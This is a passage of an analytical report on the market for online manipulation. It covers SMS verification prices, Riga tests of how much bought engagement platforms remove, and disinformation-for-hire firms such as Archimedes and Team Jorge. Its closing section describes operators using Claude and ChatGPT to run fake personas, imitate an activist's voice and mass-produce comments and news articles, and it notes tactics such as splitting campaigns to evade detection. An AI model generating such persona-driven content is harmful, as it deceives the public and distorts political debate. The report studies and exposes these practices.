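Devumi's prices became public because journalists and prosecutors examined that one company. Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues built an index of daily SMS verification prices in 197 countries for more than 500 platforms (*Mapping the online manipulation economy*, *Science*, 2025). They identified seventeen vendors and focused on the ten with the most web traffic. The index uses prices from four at a time and keeps the others in reserve. It also records how many verifications each vendor has in stock. The study covered July 2024 to July 2025.

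The price of a code sent by text message varied widely between countries. Averaged across platforms, a code cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia. The researchers attribute the high prices to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification to buy them. Britain has since passed a law against SIM farms.

For many purposes, though, a buyer can avoid the expensive countries. Jon Roozenbeek, the other leader of the project, points out that an account registered in Russia can post about American elections on Facebook and most users will not notice. When users can't see where an account was registered, the buyer can choose whichever country is cheapest.

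Unlike the other platforms, WhatsApp and Telegram tie an account to a phone number that other users can often see. A Japanese voter would probably wonder about a message from a Russian number, so the buyer needs a local one. Codes averaged $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, compared with $0.11 for TikTok and LinkedIn, $0.10 for Instagram and X, and $0.08 for Meta, which presumably means Facebook because Instagram is listed separately.

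The same difference appeared when the researchers compared prices on eight large platforms during the 30 days before 61 national elections. The price of a Telegram account rose by an average of 12 percent and that of a WhatsApp account by 15 percent, but they found no such rise on Facebook or Instagram. They attribute this to influence operations needing local phone numbers for the messaging apps, which concentrates extra demand on one country's small supply. A campaign on Facebook can use accounts from any country, and demand for Facebook accounts is high all year.

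The explanation is plausible, and prices did rise on the two platforms where it predicts an increase. But a price doesn't identify the buyer. Ordinary scammers may also be more active when voters expect messages from strangers, and prices can rise because vendors have fewer phone numbers to sell. The increases are also small in dollar terms, about 11 cents for a Telegram account and 15 cents for a WhatsApp account at the average prices. An operation that needs a thousand WhatsApp accounts would pay roughly $150 more, which is unlikely to deter it.

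A listed price is also a poor guide to quality. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, codes from one large vendor worked 21 percent of the time, while codes from another worked over 90 percent of the time. If both vendors charged 10 cents for every attempt, a working account would cost about 48 cents from the first and about 11 cents from the second. Much of the difference in success rates comes from the type of number. Communications companies rent virtual numbers to businesses in bulk. These numbers are cheap, but they often carry information that identifies them as business numbers, and many platforms now reject them. A number on a physical SIM from an ordinary phone company looks like any other customer's.

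The index measures only asking prices on the open market. Dek notes that governments often use their own closed systems, although he suspects they still outsource some of the work to smaller sellers. A large stock of codes is also weak evidence of demand, because a vendor can offer the same card for hundreds of platforms whether or not anyone wants codes for all of them.

### Testing the platforms with a few hundred euros

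The Riga centre tested how much purchased engagement the platforms removed. Between September and November 2025, its researchers registered 28 fake accounts, four on each of seven platforms, and published 126 posts. They then bought followers, likes, comments, shares and views for those posts from ten sellers. They used only non-political content to avoid influencing real debates.

The orders brought 17,553 comments, 37,814 likes, 16,025 shares and 27,653 views, a total of 99,045. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give the total as more than 100,000, presumably because they also count followers. They identified 30,011 accounts behind the engagement. After five weeks the platforms had removed an average of 50.4 percent of them, the highest rate in the series.

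| Platform | Fake accounts removed, 2024 | Fake accounts removed, 2025 | Engagement left after four weeks, 2024 | Engagement left after four weeks, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 2% | 96% | 99% | 70% |
| X | 50% | 82% | 62% | 43% |
| YouTube | 2% | 55% | 79% | 56% |
| Bluesky | Not tested | 55% | Not tested | 100% |
| Facebook | 25% | 39% | 93% | 79% |
| Instagram | 10% | 22% | 99% | 84% |
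| TikTok | 3% | 4% | Nearly 100% | 68% or 83% |

The latest report compares the 50.4 percent with 13 percent in 2024, but the 2024 report gave 15 percent. The lower figure appears to be an arithmetic error. The removal rates for the six platforms tested in 2024 average 15 percent, and the average is 13 only if one divides their sum by seven, as if Bluesky had been tested and had removed nothing. The same error would explain why the latest report also gives lower averages for 2021 and 2022 than the 2024 report did. Without Bluesky, the 2025 average is still about 50 percent, so the improvement is real, though slightly smaller than it looks. The researchers also gave the platforms a little more time in 2025, waiting five weeks instead of four.

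Much of the increase comes from VKontakte, a Russian network that went from removing 2 percent of the accounts to removing 96 percent. The researchers cannot say why, though they note that the change would fit Russia's broader tightening of digital control. On the other five platforms in both tests, the average share removed rose from 18 to 40 percent. YouTube and X improved most, while TikTok hardly changed.

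Buyers care more about a post's engagement count than about the accounts behind it, and removing the accounts doesn't always lower the count. Bluesky removed more than half of the fake accounts but none of the engagement. VKontakte removed almost all of the accounts, yet 70 percent of their likes and other activity still counted. On X, 43 percent of the engagement remained, so a buyer who wanted a thousand interactions to last a month would have to order about 2,300. At these prices, that is more an irritation than an obstacle. Sellers also replace engagement that platforms remove. In 2020, Bay and colleagues saw Facebook remove up to 90 percent of some fake views before the sellers restored them.

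Delivery has also slowed. About 96 percent of the order arrived within three days in 2024, compared with about 76.5 percent in 2025. The researchers treat slow delivery as a sign of resistance, since a seller who fears detection sends the likes in small batches. A delay of a few days would matter little to Marion's employers, with three weeks to influence the council.

Reporting fake accounts to the platforms did not help much. After the five weeks, the researchers reported a sample of those still online. Facebook removed the largest share, nearly a quarter. X removed only 2.5 percent, although it had been among the best at finding fakes on its own. TikTok was the only company that agreed to discuss the results. It removed the fake activity from the posts the researchers showed it, but left similar activity on other posts.

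The centre also tried advertising for the first time. The researchers bought ready-made advertising accounts for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, set one up on X, and used these accounts to buy advertisements. For €130 they received 206,234 views and 200 likes. Unlike the views a panel sells, these came from the platforms showing the advertisements to their users, many of them presumably real. The researchers then spent €121 on fake comments under the advertisements. The sellers delivered more than three times the number ordered on Instagram, about a quarter on X, about a fifth on YouTube, and almost none on Facebook and TikTok.

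Some of the report's figures are inconsistent. It gives €252 as the cost of the main test, but its summary gives the same sum for the advertising test, whose two parts add up to €251. The numbers of comments in the two tests are also suspiciously close, at 17,553 and 17,442, so the researchers may have counted some purchases in both. The cost of the main test is uncertain, but nothing in the report suggests that it was more than a few hundred euros. The share of TikTok engagement that remained after four weeks is 83.13 percent in the text but 68.13 percent in the table. The higher figure fits the text's grouping of TikTok with Instagram among the weaker platforms, because at the lower figure TikTok would have done better than Facebook. Either figure is an improvement on the year before.

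### Six rounds since 2019

The centre has repeated the test six times, changing the platforms, sellers and quantities. The rounds of 2019, 2020, 2024 and 2025 show how much the purchases varied.

| Year of test | Spending | Posts | Sellers | Engagement received | Accounts identified | Share left after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | €300 | 105 | 16 | About 54,000 | 18,739 | About 80% |
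| 2020 | €300 | 39 | 3 | About 338,000 | 8,036 | Over 98% |
| 2024 | €58 | 44 | 6 | About 24,000 | 6,632 | 86% |
| 2025 | €252, as reported | 126 | 10 | Over 100,000 | 30,011 | 72% or 74%, averaging the platforms |

The table does not establish a price trend. In 2020, €300 bought six times as much engagement as in 2019, but 96 percent of it was views, which are the cheapest product and which platforms seldom removed. Excluding views, over 80 percent of the 2020 engagement remained after four weeks, about the same as in 2019.

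For a fairer comparison, the centre prices a fixed basket of 100 likes, 100 comments, 100 followers and 1,000 views on each platform. The basket cost slightly more in 2020 than in 2019, and about the same as in 2018. Between 2022 and 2024 it became cheaper on every platform except VKontakte. In 2025 its price rose on X, YouTube and Instagram and fell on Facebook, TikTok and VKontakte. Fake engagement was already cheap when the centre started, and its price has fluctuated since then without falling steadily.

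Price differences between products have lasted longer than any trend in prices over time. According to the University of Cambridge, a 2022 study found that €10 bought about 90,000 views or 200 comments on a typical post, so one comment cost 5 cents, as much as 450 views. Software can add views almost without limit, but by 2020 Facebook and Twitter had become fairly good at blocking automated comments, so sellers had to use more human labour. The comments Bay and Fredheim bought in their 2019 test were phrases such as "Hello!" and "Thank you!", which would do little for the campaign against the lorry ban.

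Platforms might do better or worse against a real campaign than they did in these tests. Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk suspect that their 2024 orders were too small to trigger detection systems that look for large operations, but they add that an operator could exploit this by splitting a large campaign into small ones. Almost nobody saw the test posts, so no irritated readers reported them, whereas readers might have reported Marion's.

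The researchers also looked at the fake accounts' other activity, which gives some idea of who the other customers were. In 2019 Bay and Fredheim estimated that over 90 percent of purchased engagement served commercial purposes, but they also found engagement bought for 721 political pages and 52 official government pages. In later rounds, the activity mostly involved cryptocurrency, personal blogs and online shops, while the political material became more varied. In 2025 accounts on several platforms followed or promoted content praising China's armed forces.

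The political examples need careful reading, because a politician's fake followers do not prove that the politician or a supporter bought them. Bot farms make their accounts look human by having them follow popular pages and like posts that nobody paid to promote. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot establish who was behind the Chinese material, and the commercial estimate has the same weakness. But a political client does not need a specialised supplier, since the same accounts can promote both a crypto coin and a candidate.

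### What the sellers earn

Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit helped the centre trace its payments in the 2025 test. The researchers had made ten cryptocurrency payments on one day, one to each seller, totalling about $230. Cryptocurrencies keep a public record of transfers between numbered addresses, so anyone who knows a seller's address can add up what has arrived there. Four payments went to addresses that appeared to belong to the sellers, while the other six went into payment firms' pooled wallets, where the researchers lost track of them.

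| Seller | Period | Incoming transfers | Total received | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RU1 | September 2023 to October 2025 | 681 | $265,261 | About $10,200 |
| UK2 | July 2023 to October 2025 | 1,307 | $123,714 | About $4,400 |
| US1 | April 2023 to October 2025 | 42 | $36,152 | About $1,200 |
| UK1 | January to October 2025 | 77 | $7,808 | About $780 |

The codes stand for the sellers' apparent locations, which the researchers did not verify. RU1 is probably Russian.

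These totals are partial because each covers a single address. A seller can create a new address in seconds and may use several at once for different currencies or payment firms. The totals leave out money that customers paid by other means or that a payment firm sent elsewhere. The four sellers are also a small sample, since Bay and Fredheim had already found hundreds of providers by 2019.

The totals could also be too high. For RU1 and US1, the investigators inferred who owned the addresses from payment patterns because their tracing software had not linked the addresses to anyone. An address may also receive money from another business. The sums are revenue, from which a reseller must pay its suppliers, so if one panel buys from another, adding their revenues counts the same likes twice.

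RU1's average transfer was about $390, far more than most buyers of likes would spend. Most of its money came through Cryptomus, a payment firm, so each transfer may well combine payments from many customers. The number of transfers is therefore a poor guide to the number of orders. RU1 was also very active in 2024, when many countries held elections, and much less active afterwards. Political demand might explain this pattern, but so would a switch to a different crypto address after 2024.

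Devumi's $15 million over three years comes to about $417,000 a month, roughly forty times what reached RU1's address. New York's investigators had a figure for a whole group of companies, while the Latvian investigators could see only one address per seller, so the difference in evidence may explain more of the gap than the size of the businesses does.

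## Who sells whole campaigns, and who buys them?

The owner of an engagement panel sells a thousand likes, and the customer can count them. During the 2010s, other firms began selling results that are much harder to check, such as an election victory or the ruin of a competitor. They used the same kinds of fake accounts and purchased likes, but they also supplied people who invented a story and chose which persona would tell it.

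### From accounts to elections

In May 2019 Facebook removed a network of fake accounts and linked some of its activity to Archimedes Group, a political consultancy in Tel Aviv. CKPG Today's *Facebook busts Israel-based campaign to disrupt elections* (2019) reported that the firm had publicly boasted that it could "change reality". The network had only 65 Facebook accounts, according to Facebook's announcement, *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From Israel* (Gleicher, 2019). But the people behind those accounts ran 161 pages, and about 2.8 million accounts followed at least one of the pages.

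Many of the pages posed as local news outlets, leak sites or fact-checkers. DFRLab's *Inauthentic Israeli Facebook Assets Target the World* describes one supposedly run by communication students in Mali to expose fake news, although its managers were in Senegal and Portugal. Another, whose name means "Proud to be from Niger", showed a mosque that a reader recognised as one in Casablanca.

DFRLab, a research group that studies online deception, found that Archimedes' pages targeted at least 13 countries. It found no shared ideology among them and concluded that the firm worked for profit. During Nigeria's 2019 election, one page showed the main challenger, Atiku Abubakar, as Darth Vader, while another was called "Team Atiku For President". DFRLab suspects that the supportive page gathered his supporters so that the firm could later aim attacks at them. The firm could also have had two rival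 clients, but other pages in its network backed the sitting president, which fits DFRLab's theory better.

Facebook did not name the clients, so researchers looked at whom the pages praised. Almost all the pages run by the team in Senegal and Portugal supported Mali's president. In Honduras the pages backed the government, according to DFRLab's *Archimedes Ran Politically Charged Facebook Ads in Crisis-Torn Honduras*. Inkyfada's *Who Profits from the Tunisian Facebook Pages Linked to Israel?* (2019) examined nearly all the content of eleven pages removed in Tunisia and found that one candidate stood out. These patterns are reasonable evidence of who benefited, but the client could have been a party, a donor or a foreign government.

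Archimedes' fees are unknown too. Its network spent about $812,000 on Facebook advertisements between December 2012 and April 2019, or a little under $11,000 a month, paid in Brazilian reals, Israeli shekels and US dollars. The network advertised its fake pages to real users for more than six years before Facebook banned the firm.

More is known about the prices of "Team Jorge", because reporters posed as customers. *Team Jorge* (Andrzejewski, 2023) describes the investigation, which the journalists' consortium Forbidden Stories organised. In the second half of 2022, reporters from Radio France, *TheMarker* and *Haaretz* pretended to represent an African leader who wanted to postpone or cancel an election. "Jorge", whom they identified as an Israeli security consultant named Tal Hanan, said the job would cost about €6 million. Hanan denies any wrongdoing.

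He showed them AIMS, a program for managing more than 30,000 personas with accounts on Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and Amazon. An associate said that one operator could handle 300. At that rate, running all 30,000 at once would take 100 people, the entire staff Hanan claimed to have. The program could also write tweets from keywords. Given "Chad", "president", "brother" and "Déby", it produced ten hostile tweets in twelve seconds, but one contained the ungrammatical phrase "president of Chad brother Déby".

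The reporters asked for a demonstration and chose a rumour that Emmanuel, an emu who had become famous online that summer, was dead. Hanan's personas spread the rumour with a hashtag, which the reporters followed to other accounts in the network and then to about 20 earlier campaigns on almost every continent. In one, the personas had attacked a British health agency while it investigated a laboratory accused of giving some 43,000 people false negative Covid results. The laboratory's owner denied any link to Jorge.

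Part of the price was for espionage. Hanan opened African officials' private Gmail and Telegram accounts in front of the reporters, and OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail* confirms that the reporters verified both this access and the fake-account campaigns. The €6 million is only an asking price, quoted to a man who supposedly spoke for a head of state. In 2015 Hanan had offered Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, eight weeks of research and preparation for $160,000 plus $40,000 in travel expenses, but that did not include the campaign itself, so the two figures do not show that his prices rose. Alberto Escorcia, a Mexican researcher who took part in the investigation, told D+C that the methods were old but effective, and therefore profitable.

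Hanan also boasted that he could place stories on French television, and played a clip from the news channel BFM TV about Monaco's yacht builders suffering from sanctions on Russia. The presenter said he had followed a lobbyist's instructions, and both men denied that money had changed hands. According to Andrzejewski, the lobbyist would not name his client and said that such deals go through several middlemen who don't know who is ultimately paying.

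### Publicists and piece-workers

Hanan's sales pitch was mostly about software, but Ong and Cabañes (2018) found that people did most of the work. For *Architects of Networked Disinformation*, they interviewed 20 campaign workers in the Philippines. Advertising and public relations executives ran the campaigns. They promoted phone companies and celebrities in their day jobs and advised politicians on the side. They hired the anonymous owners of joke and inspirational-quote pages, who had between 50,000 and 2 million followers and slipped paid posts in among their usual material. Below them, operators of fake accounts posted a set number of scripted comments each day. Most of the operators interviewed were junior employees in politicians' offices who did this work for no extra pay.

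The executives managed a persona much as they would a brand. They wrote a manual on her background, character, daily routine and politics for the employees who took turns running her account. One persona was supposed to be an attractive, well-educated young woman, but an employee captioned her beach photograph "I'm so relax". Marion would be similarly unconvincing if her night-shift writer knew nothing about spaniels. The executives were wary of bots, which one described as "stupid and obvious and easily killed".

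The work was simpler in Kenya, where researchers learned the piece rates. Mozilla Foundation's *Fellow Research Inside the Shadowy World of Disinformation for Hire in Kenya* describes how Odanga Madung and Brian Obilo traced eleven Twitter campaigns in May and June 2021. The campaigns promoted a government-backed plan to amend the constitution and attacked judges, journalists and activists who stood in its way. Anonymous organisers used WhatsApp groups to tell participants what to post and when, and paid them by phone.

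A participant earned $10 to $15 for three campaigns in a day, or about $3 to $5 each. Supervisors, who made sure the hashtags trended, received up to $500 a month, according to The Elephant, a Kenyan publication. One participant said that some also rented verified accounts to help a hashtag trend, though the account owners the researchers contacted denied it. Eight of the eleven hashtags reached Twitter's trending list.

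A company could also buy a place on that list openly, for $3,500 a day, from the agency that sold Twitter's advertising in Kenya. The eleven campaigns involved 3,742 accounts, an average of 340 per campaign if no account took part in more than one. At that size, paying a separate person for every account would have cost between $1,100 and $1,700 per campaign, plus the supervisors' pay. A covert campaign was therefore probably cheaper than the advertisement, and readers could not see that anyone had paid for it.

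| Seller | Size | Prices | Clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archimedes Group, banned in 2019 | 65 Facebook accounts and 161 pages | Fees unknown; $812,000 spent on advertisements | Unnamed; pages favoured particular candidates and governments |
| Team Jorge, 2022 | Over 30,000 personas and, by its own account, about 100 staff | About €6 million asked for one campaign | Unnamed; claimed 33 presidential campaigns |
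| Philippine publicists, 2016–2017 | Teams of freelancers; influencers with 50,000 to 2 million followers | Influencers' pay rose with likes and retweets | Local and national politicians across the political spectrum |
| Kenyan hashtag organisers, 2021 | 3,742 accounts in eleven campaigns | $10 to $15 a day per participant; up to $500 a month for supervisors | Unnamed; the campaigns supported the constitutional plan |

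During Nigeria's 2023 election, prominent influencers hired by parties or candidates earned up to an estimated 500,000 naira a month (about $1,000 at the time), according to EMEA Tribune's *Hashtags for hire*.

### Counting the firms

In *Industrialized Disinformation*, Bradshaw, Bailey and Howard (2021) of the Oxford Internet Institute found 48 instances worldwide in 2020 of private companies running online manipulation for a political actor. They also found more than 65 firms that had offered the service since 2018, and almost $60 million spent on hiring such firms since 2009. The Irish Examiner's *Political parties globally spend millions to manipulate public opinion online, says report* describes the 48 as countries, nearly double the number a year earlier. Both could be right if the researchers recorded one instance per country.

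The $60 million is almost certainly far too low, since it includes only spending that researchers could find. In *Political Economy of Covert Influence Operations in the 2022 Philippine Elections*, Gaw, Bunquin and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate the hidden spending in one country. They scored influencers' accounts on 18 indicators of covert campaigning and identified 1,425 accounts, mostly on YouTube and TikTok, with several kinds of evidence against them. They then modelled what the presidential and vice-presidential campaigns would have paid, which gave a range of $10.9 million to $27 million. They got the lower figure by assuming that some influencers were on retainers, and the higher one by assuming payment for each post.

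If those sums cover all 1,425 accounts, the average is between about $7,600 and $19,000 per account. The sums are estimates from a model, with no invoices to confirm them, and some of the influencers may have campaigned for free. The lower estimate for this one election is 18 percent of the total the Oxford researchers found for the whole world over more than a decade, though their total counts fees to firms, not payments to influencers.

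### Buying praise and an attack

A campaign for a private company can cost much less than one for a president. Recorded Future's *The Price of Influence* describes how researchers at the security company went to Russian-language criminal forums in 2019 and bought two campaigns about a firm they had invented. Posing as the firm's owner, they hired a seller they code-named Raskolnikov to praise it. They also posed as a competitor with a grudge and hired "Doctor Zhivago" to attack it. Neither seller knew that the firm did not exist, according to Axios' *Disinformation as a service crosses borders with ease* (2019).

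| Item | Raskolnikov (praise) | Doctor Zhivago (attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Article of up to 1,000 characters | $45 | $15 |
| Social media | $150 for accounts and content on Facebook and similar sites | $8 for a post or comment |
| Promotion | $350 to $550 a month | $1,500 for 10 to 15 days |
| Listed price of an article on the same Manchester website | $600 | $1,340 |
| Total the researchers paid | $1,850 | $4,200 |

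Placing an article cost far more than writing one. Doctor Zhivago charged $15 to write an article and several hundred dollars or more to get it published. Prices rose with the outlet's reputation, up to $49,440 for the *Financial Times* on Raskolnikov's list. An outlet's presence on a criminal's price list does not show that it sells him space or even knows about him, though some of the cheaper sites may sell sponsored articles to anyone. Doctor Zhivago asked more than twice as much as Raskolnikov for several of the same websites, so at least one of the two sellers was adding a large margin.

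Raskolnikov also offered ten comments for $100, roughly 200 times the price of a comment from a panel. The extra money presumably bought comments that referred to the article.

To praise the firm, Raskolnikov opened accounts in its name, gathered over 100 followers for each and placed two articles, one in a little-known outlet and the other in a newspaper almost a century old. The researchers had to send the drafts back several times because the English was poor. Doctor Zhivago, whose English was better, placed articles accusing the firm of mistreating its employees, posted links to them from old accounts and used newer accounts to repeat the links. The group normally created a few thousand accounts for a job like this, expecting platforms to ban many of them. Without being asked, it also offered to report the invented firm to the police for human trafficking.

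Both campaigns were running in less than a month. Afterwards, a search for the firm's name brought up the praise, and a search for its web address brought up the accusations, so the sellers delivered roughly what they had promised. But the firm had no customers, so the test could not show whether the attack would have reduced a real company's sales. Recorded Future sells protection against threats like these, which gives it some reason to stress how easy the purchase was.

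### Invented salespeople

Companies use some of the same methods to find customers. *This salesperson does not exist*, a Stanford University study of fake LinkedIn profiles, identifies three practices that are useful in both politics and sales: inventing personas, giving them AI-generated faces and outsourcing the work.

Suppose a software company wants to contact 10,000 managers. If its five real salespeople write to 2,000 strangers each, LinkedIn may well restrict their accounts. A contractor can spread the messages over a hundred invented salespeople and refer anyone who replies to a real salesperson. The company doesn't risk its employees' accounts, and can blame the contractor if someone notices. Generated faces help because there is no original photograph of a real person to find. The profile pictures in Hanan's program seem to have been stolen, and anyone who finds the original of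 a stolen picture can expose the persona.

The managers are deceived about whom they are talking to, but they usually learn which company wants their business, whereas Marion's readers never learn about the delivery company. The software company can also count the resulting meetings to judge whether the contractor was worth hiring.

### Why governments hire companies

Many governments employ their own people to write posts. China's government has long used civil servants and volunteers, but it has also created a large market for private help. In *Outsourcing Influence*, a German Marshall Fund report, Ohlberg (2026) traces that market mainly to fear of public anger at home. Chinese officials' careers can suffer if online criticism in their area gets out of hand. In 2016 a central directive made government units at every level responsible for responding quickly to such incidents. Police forces,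 propaganda departments, courts, hospitals, universities and tax offices began routinely buying services to monitor what people said about them.

ChinaFile's *Key Takeaways* draws on about 3,100 public procurement notices for monitoring and controlling opinion, dated between January 2007 and August 2020. According to Ohlberg, many firms compete to serve the public bodies that issued them, often locally, and a large share belong to state media or grew out of them. Many also sell software for organising paid or volunteer commenters. One product, "Army Dog", lets an administrator assign tasks, distribute talking points and track what each commenter has done.

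These firms offer skills and capacity that a county propaganda office lacks. Few of its employees could write convincingly in English, and fewer could build a system that monitors several platforms at once. A firm can build such a system once and sell it to hundreds of offices. Firms can also work faster by buying missing parts from partners, and GoLaxy's files list such partners. Some firms offer researchers a share of the profits. The chairman of Zhongke Wenge, which grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, said that scientists held shares in the company to encourage their "entrepreneurial enthusiasm".

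Most of this work is domestic, but some of it takes place on foreign platforms. Chinese citizens and emigrants use these platforms, so even small cities with few international connections want contractors who can control thousands of accounts on them. Military and intelligence units have more ambitious aims abroad, though they rarely publish what they buy.

GoLaxy, a Beijing company with roots in the same academy, sells to this part of the market. Researchers at Vanderbilt University obtained 399 pages of its internal documents, according to The Record, and Goldstein and Benson have published the archive in *The GoLaxy Documents*. According to *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026), the files describe collecting social media data to profile individuals and then using AI personas to engage and manipulate them. Researchers told Defense One (2025) that the company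 has run campaigns aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan.

Deniability is easy to see in GoLaxy's case, although Ohlberg puts more weight on skills and scale. The company denies that it built a bot network or answers to any government agency. Its chairman is also deputy director of a state research institute, and it has publicly listed military and security bodies among its clients, but nobody has publicly confirmed that the government controls the company directly. If one of its campaigns were exposed, officials could describe it as the work of a private company, and outsiders would struggle to prove which agency had ordered it.

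Researchers disagree about how much GoLaxy can do. In an essay that The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) also ran, Goldstein and Benson called AI-driven propaganda "operational, sophisticated" and already at work on a large scale. Ohlberg is more cautious. She reports that the accounts named in the files were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. Fully automatic systems, she adds, were largely still being tested. The company also had trouble creating personas on Facebook and complained of limited funding. To avoid detection, it had to make each persona behave like a separate person, which made expansion more expensive. The accounts and the budget problems are better evidence than the company's descriptions of its technology, so Ohlberg's view seems more accurate for the period the files cover.

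### What the client can count

The delivery company can see whether the council drops the ban, but not how the council would have voted without the letters. Suppose the ban had a 30 percent chance of failing anyway and the letters raised that chance to 40 percent, which would be a very good result. The company has only one vote to go by, and by the usual statistical standards, detecting that difference reliably would take about 350 votes with letters and 350 without.

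The company therefore has to judge the agency by its activity, which gives the agency a reason to produce whatever the company counts. Kenyan workers said that clients judged most campaigns by whether the hashtag trended. "I'm not sure what our jobs would look like without that target," one told the researchers. In the Philippines, influencers earned more when their posts got more likes and retweets. One of them paired a politician's messages with photographs of shirtless male celebrities, a reasonable way to get likes, but this ruined the "squeaky clean image" the strategist was trying to build.

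A demonstration has the same weakness. Grace, a Philippine strategist, would tell a prospective client to go online at six in the evening, then have her influencers make a hashtag trend while he watched. She won at least one client this way. The dead emu hashtag was a similar test. Both demonstrations showed that the seller controlled enough accounts to move a hashtag, but not that voters would care.

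Past results are not much more useful. Hanan said that 27 of his 33 presidential campaigns had succeeded. Even if that is true, a firm that had no effect but worked for candidates who each had an 80 percent chance of winning would expect about 26 victories. The firm keeps its clients secret, so a prospective client can't ask them what it contributed. Secrecy also makes it hard to complain. Gaw and colleagues found that Philippine politicians made deals with influencers without contracts, so a client who felt cheated could hardly go to court.

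The person who orders the campaign may not want a strict test either. A Chinese official whose career depends on managing public anger needs to show superiors that he or she did something. GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) reports that Chinese propagandists used ChatGPT to write both posts and performance reviews describing the work to their bosses. Another Chinese operation used it to write marketing material about itself. The reviews and the marketing material were written for readers who decide on pay or contracts, though neither proves that anyone exaggerated.

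Workers can mislead their employers in the same way. Risa, a young graduate in a Philippine mayoral candidate's office, had to run a fake Facebook account and hated it. Her account had only 20 friends, while her colleagues' accounts attracted 500. Ong and Cabañes suspect that she sabotaged it. The candidate may have believed he had another active supporter online.

The problem is smaller when the client wants activity rather than persuasion, because the client can see the result. An official who wants to bury criticism under hundreds of other posts can open the page and see whether it worked. Ohlberg notes that even simple bot networks can do this, or can report a critic's posts so many times that a platform removes them. A client who wants to wear down an activist can see whether she posts less often, as some of the Kenyan targets did.

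## What did language models change?

The Philippine publicists needed a manual to make the several employees behind a persona sound like one woman. A language model, an AI system that writes text on request, can follow such a manual for every post, in almost any language, without anyone having to work at night.

Commercial operators were using language models by 2024. In May of that year OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reported that STOIC, a political campaign firm in Tel Aviv, had used its models to write articles and comments about the war in Gaza and later about India's election. OpenAI rated none of the operations in that report above Category Two on the Breakout Scale. STOIC used the models mostly to write. Since then, operators have also used models to make some decisions, do much of the programming and write reports to clients.

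### Running a persona with a model

Suppose the delivery company's agency wants to run its two hundred fake residents with a handful of staff. An employee describes the town and asks a model for residents who would plausibly object to the lorry ban. One of them is Marion, with her nursing career, her spaniel and her garden. A model normally starts each new session with no record of her, so the agency saves these details in a file, which its program supplies each time. Anthropic found in 2026 that operators increasingly relied on stored files instead of writing new instructions. Some of the files listed banned words and approved sources.

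Two hundred residents who all wrote in the same style would look suspicious, so the program requests a different voice for each. Operators can also copy a real person's voice. In one case, which Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, operators gave Claude about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts and then used it to hold live conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know. The group was a political movement, but a hired firm could use the same method.

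The program then collects new posts from Marion's Facebook groups and gives each one to the model, together with her file and the client's aim. The model chooses whether she should like, share, comment on or ignore the post. If a neighbour posts a picture of a lost cat, Marion might like it, which helps her look like an ordinary resident. If a cyclist complains that lorries wake him at four, she might reply that the pharmacy needs its morning delivery.

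Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 personas on X and Facebook in this way, for clients in several countries. Claude also wrote replies in the appropriate language, wrote prompts for image generators and assessed the resulting pictures. The personas "engaged with" tens of thousands of real accounts, but that phrase doesn't show how many of those people answered. Nothing went viral. Much like Marion's employers, the operator seems to have preferred a long, steady presence with moderate-sounding opinions.

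Translation no longer requires a native speaker. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a team that wrote instructions in Chinese, received comments in English, and posted them on X under the names of supposed Americans. The comments blamed data centres for higher electricity bills and appeared beside links to genuine news stories. The team also posed as Chinese immigrants, including students, mothers and clerks, to encourage a YouTuber to criticise the United States.

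The operators probably worked for a private technology company with Chinese provincial governments as clients. Ohlberg says one reason to hire a firm is the shortage of officials who can write convincing English. A language model removes that reason, but these clients apparently hired a firm anyway. The firm may have offered other skills, since its staff also used ChatGPT to write code for logging in to accounts and to polish a detailed report on building an audience on Facebook. OpenAI found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own accounts. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it has an interest in how the public sees opposition to them, though it acknowledges that the campaign exploited concerns people already had.

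### Comments by the thousand

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that Comm&Sense, a Philippine marketing company, used ChatGPT for almost every stage of a campaign. Its staff gave the model political social media posts, especially about President Ferdinand Marcos Jr., and asked it to suggest themes for replies. They then asked for large batches of comments on each theme, usually of ten words or fewer, in English or a mixture of English and Tagalog. Most of the comments praised Marcos or attacked Vice-President Sara Duterte.

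They also had ChatGPT write sales pitches and statistical analyses of the campaign, probably for the current client and for future ones. The pitches mentioned five TikTok channels that promoted the president's agenda. OpenAI found the channels, which all posted the same videos with different captions. Dozens of accounts with ten or fewer followers commented on the videos, apparently to make the channels look popular.

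OpenAI called the operation "High Five", after the five channels and the comments' cheerful emojis. It posted thousands of comments on TikTok and Facebook. None that the investigators found had more than single-digit likes, replies or shares, and most had none. The operators' stated aim on Facebook was to flood the comment sections under news stories, which doesn't require likes. But under one story by the broadcaster ABS-CBN, they posted only several hundred of about 23,000 comments. If "several hundred" means 300 to 700, about one in every 33 to 77 comments was fake.

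The TikTok channels had between 6,000 and 12,000 followers each, and their videos received from under 100 to more than a million views. OpenAI distrusts these figures because so many of the comments were fake. It did not name the client. After it banned the first accounts, the operators apparently tried several times to return.

### Seventy newspapers in one account

LKM Company, the French advertising agency which changed its political messages to suit its customers, ran about 70 invented news sites. They published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. If a journalist needed an hour to rewrite each story, that would take about five years of full-time work. Anthropic traced the sites to a single Claude account.

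The process began with an article by a real journalist or a request for a new article. LKM's program prompted Claude to write each article in the same computer-readable format, so software could publish it without an editor laying out the page. The prompt specified a fixed length and three or four links to other articles, which were meant to raise the sites' search rankings. Each site also had invented journalists and a matching X account, and more than 250 other fake accounts commented on the stories. Many of those accounts had AI-generated faces, and most were created in June and July 2025.

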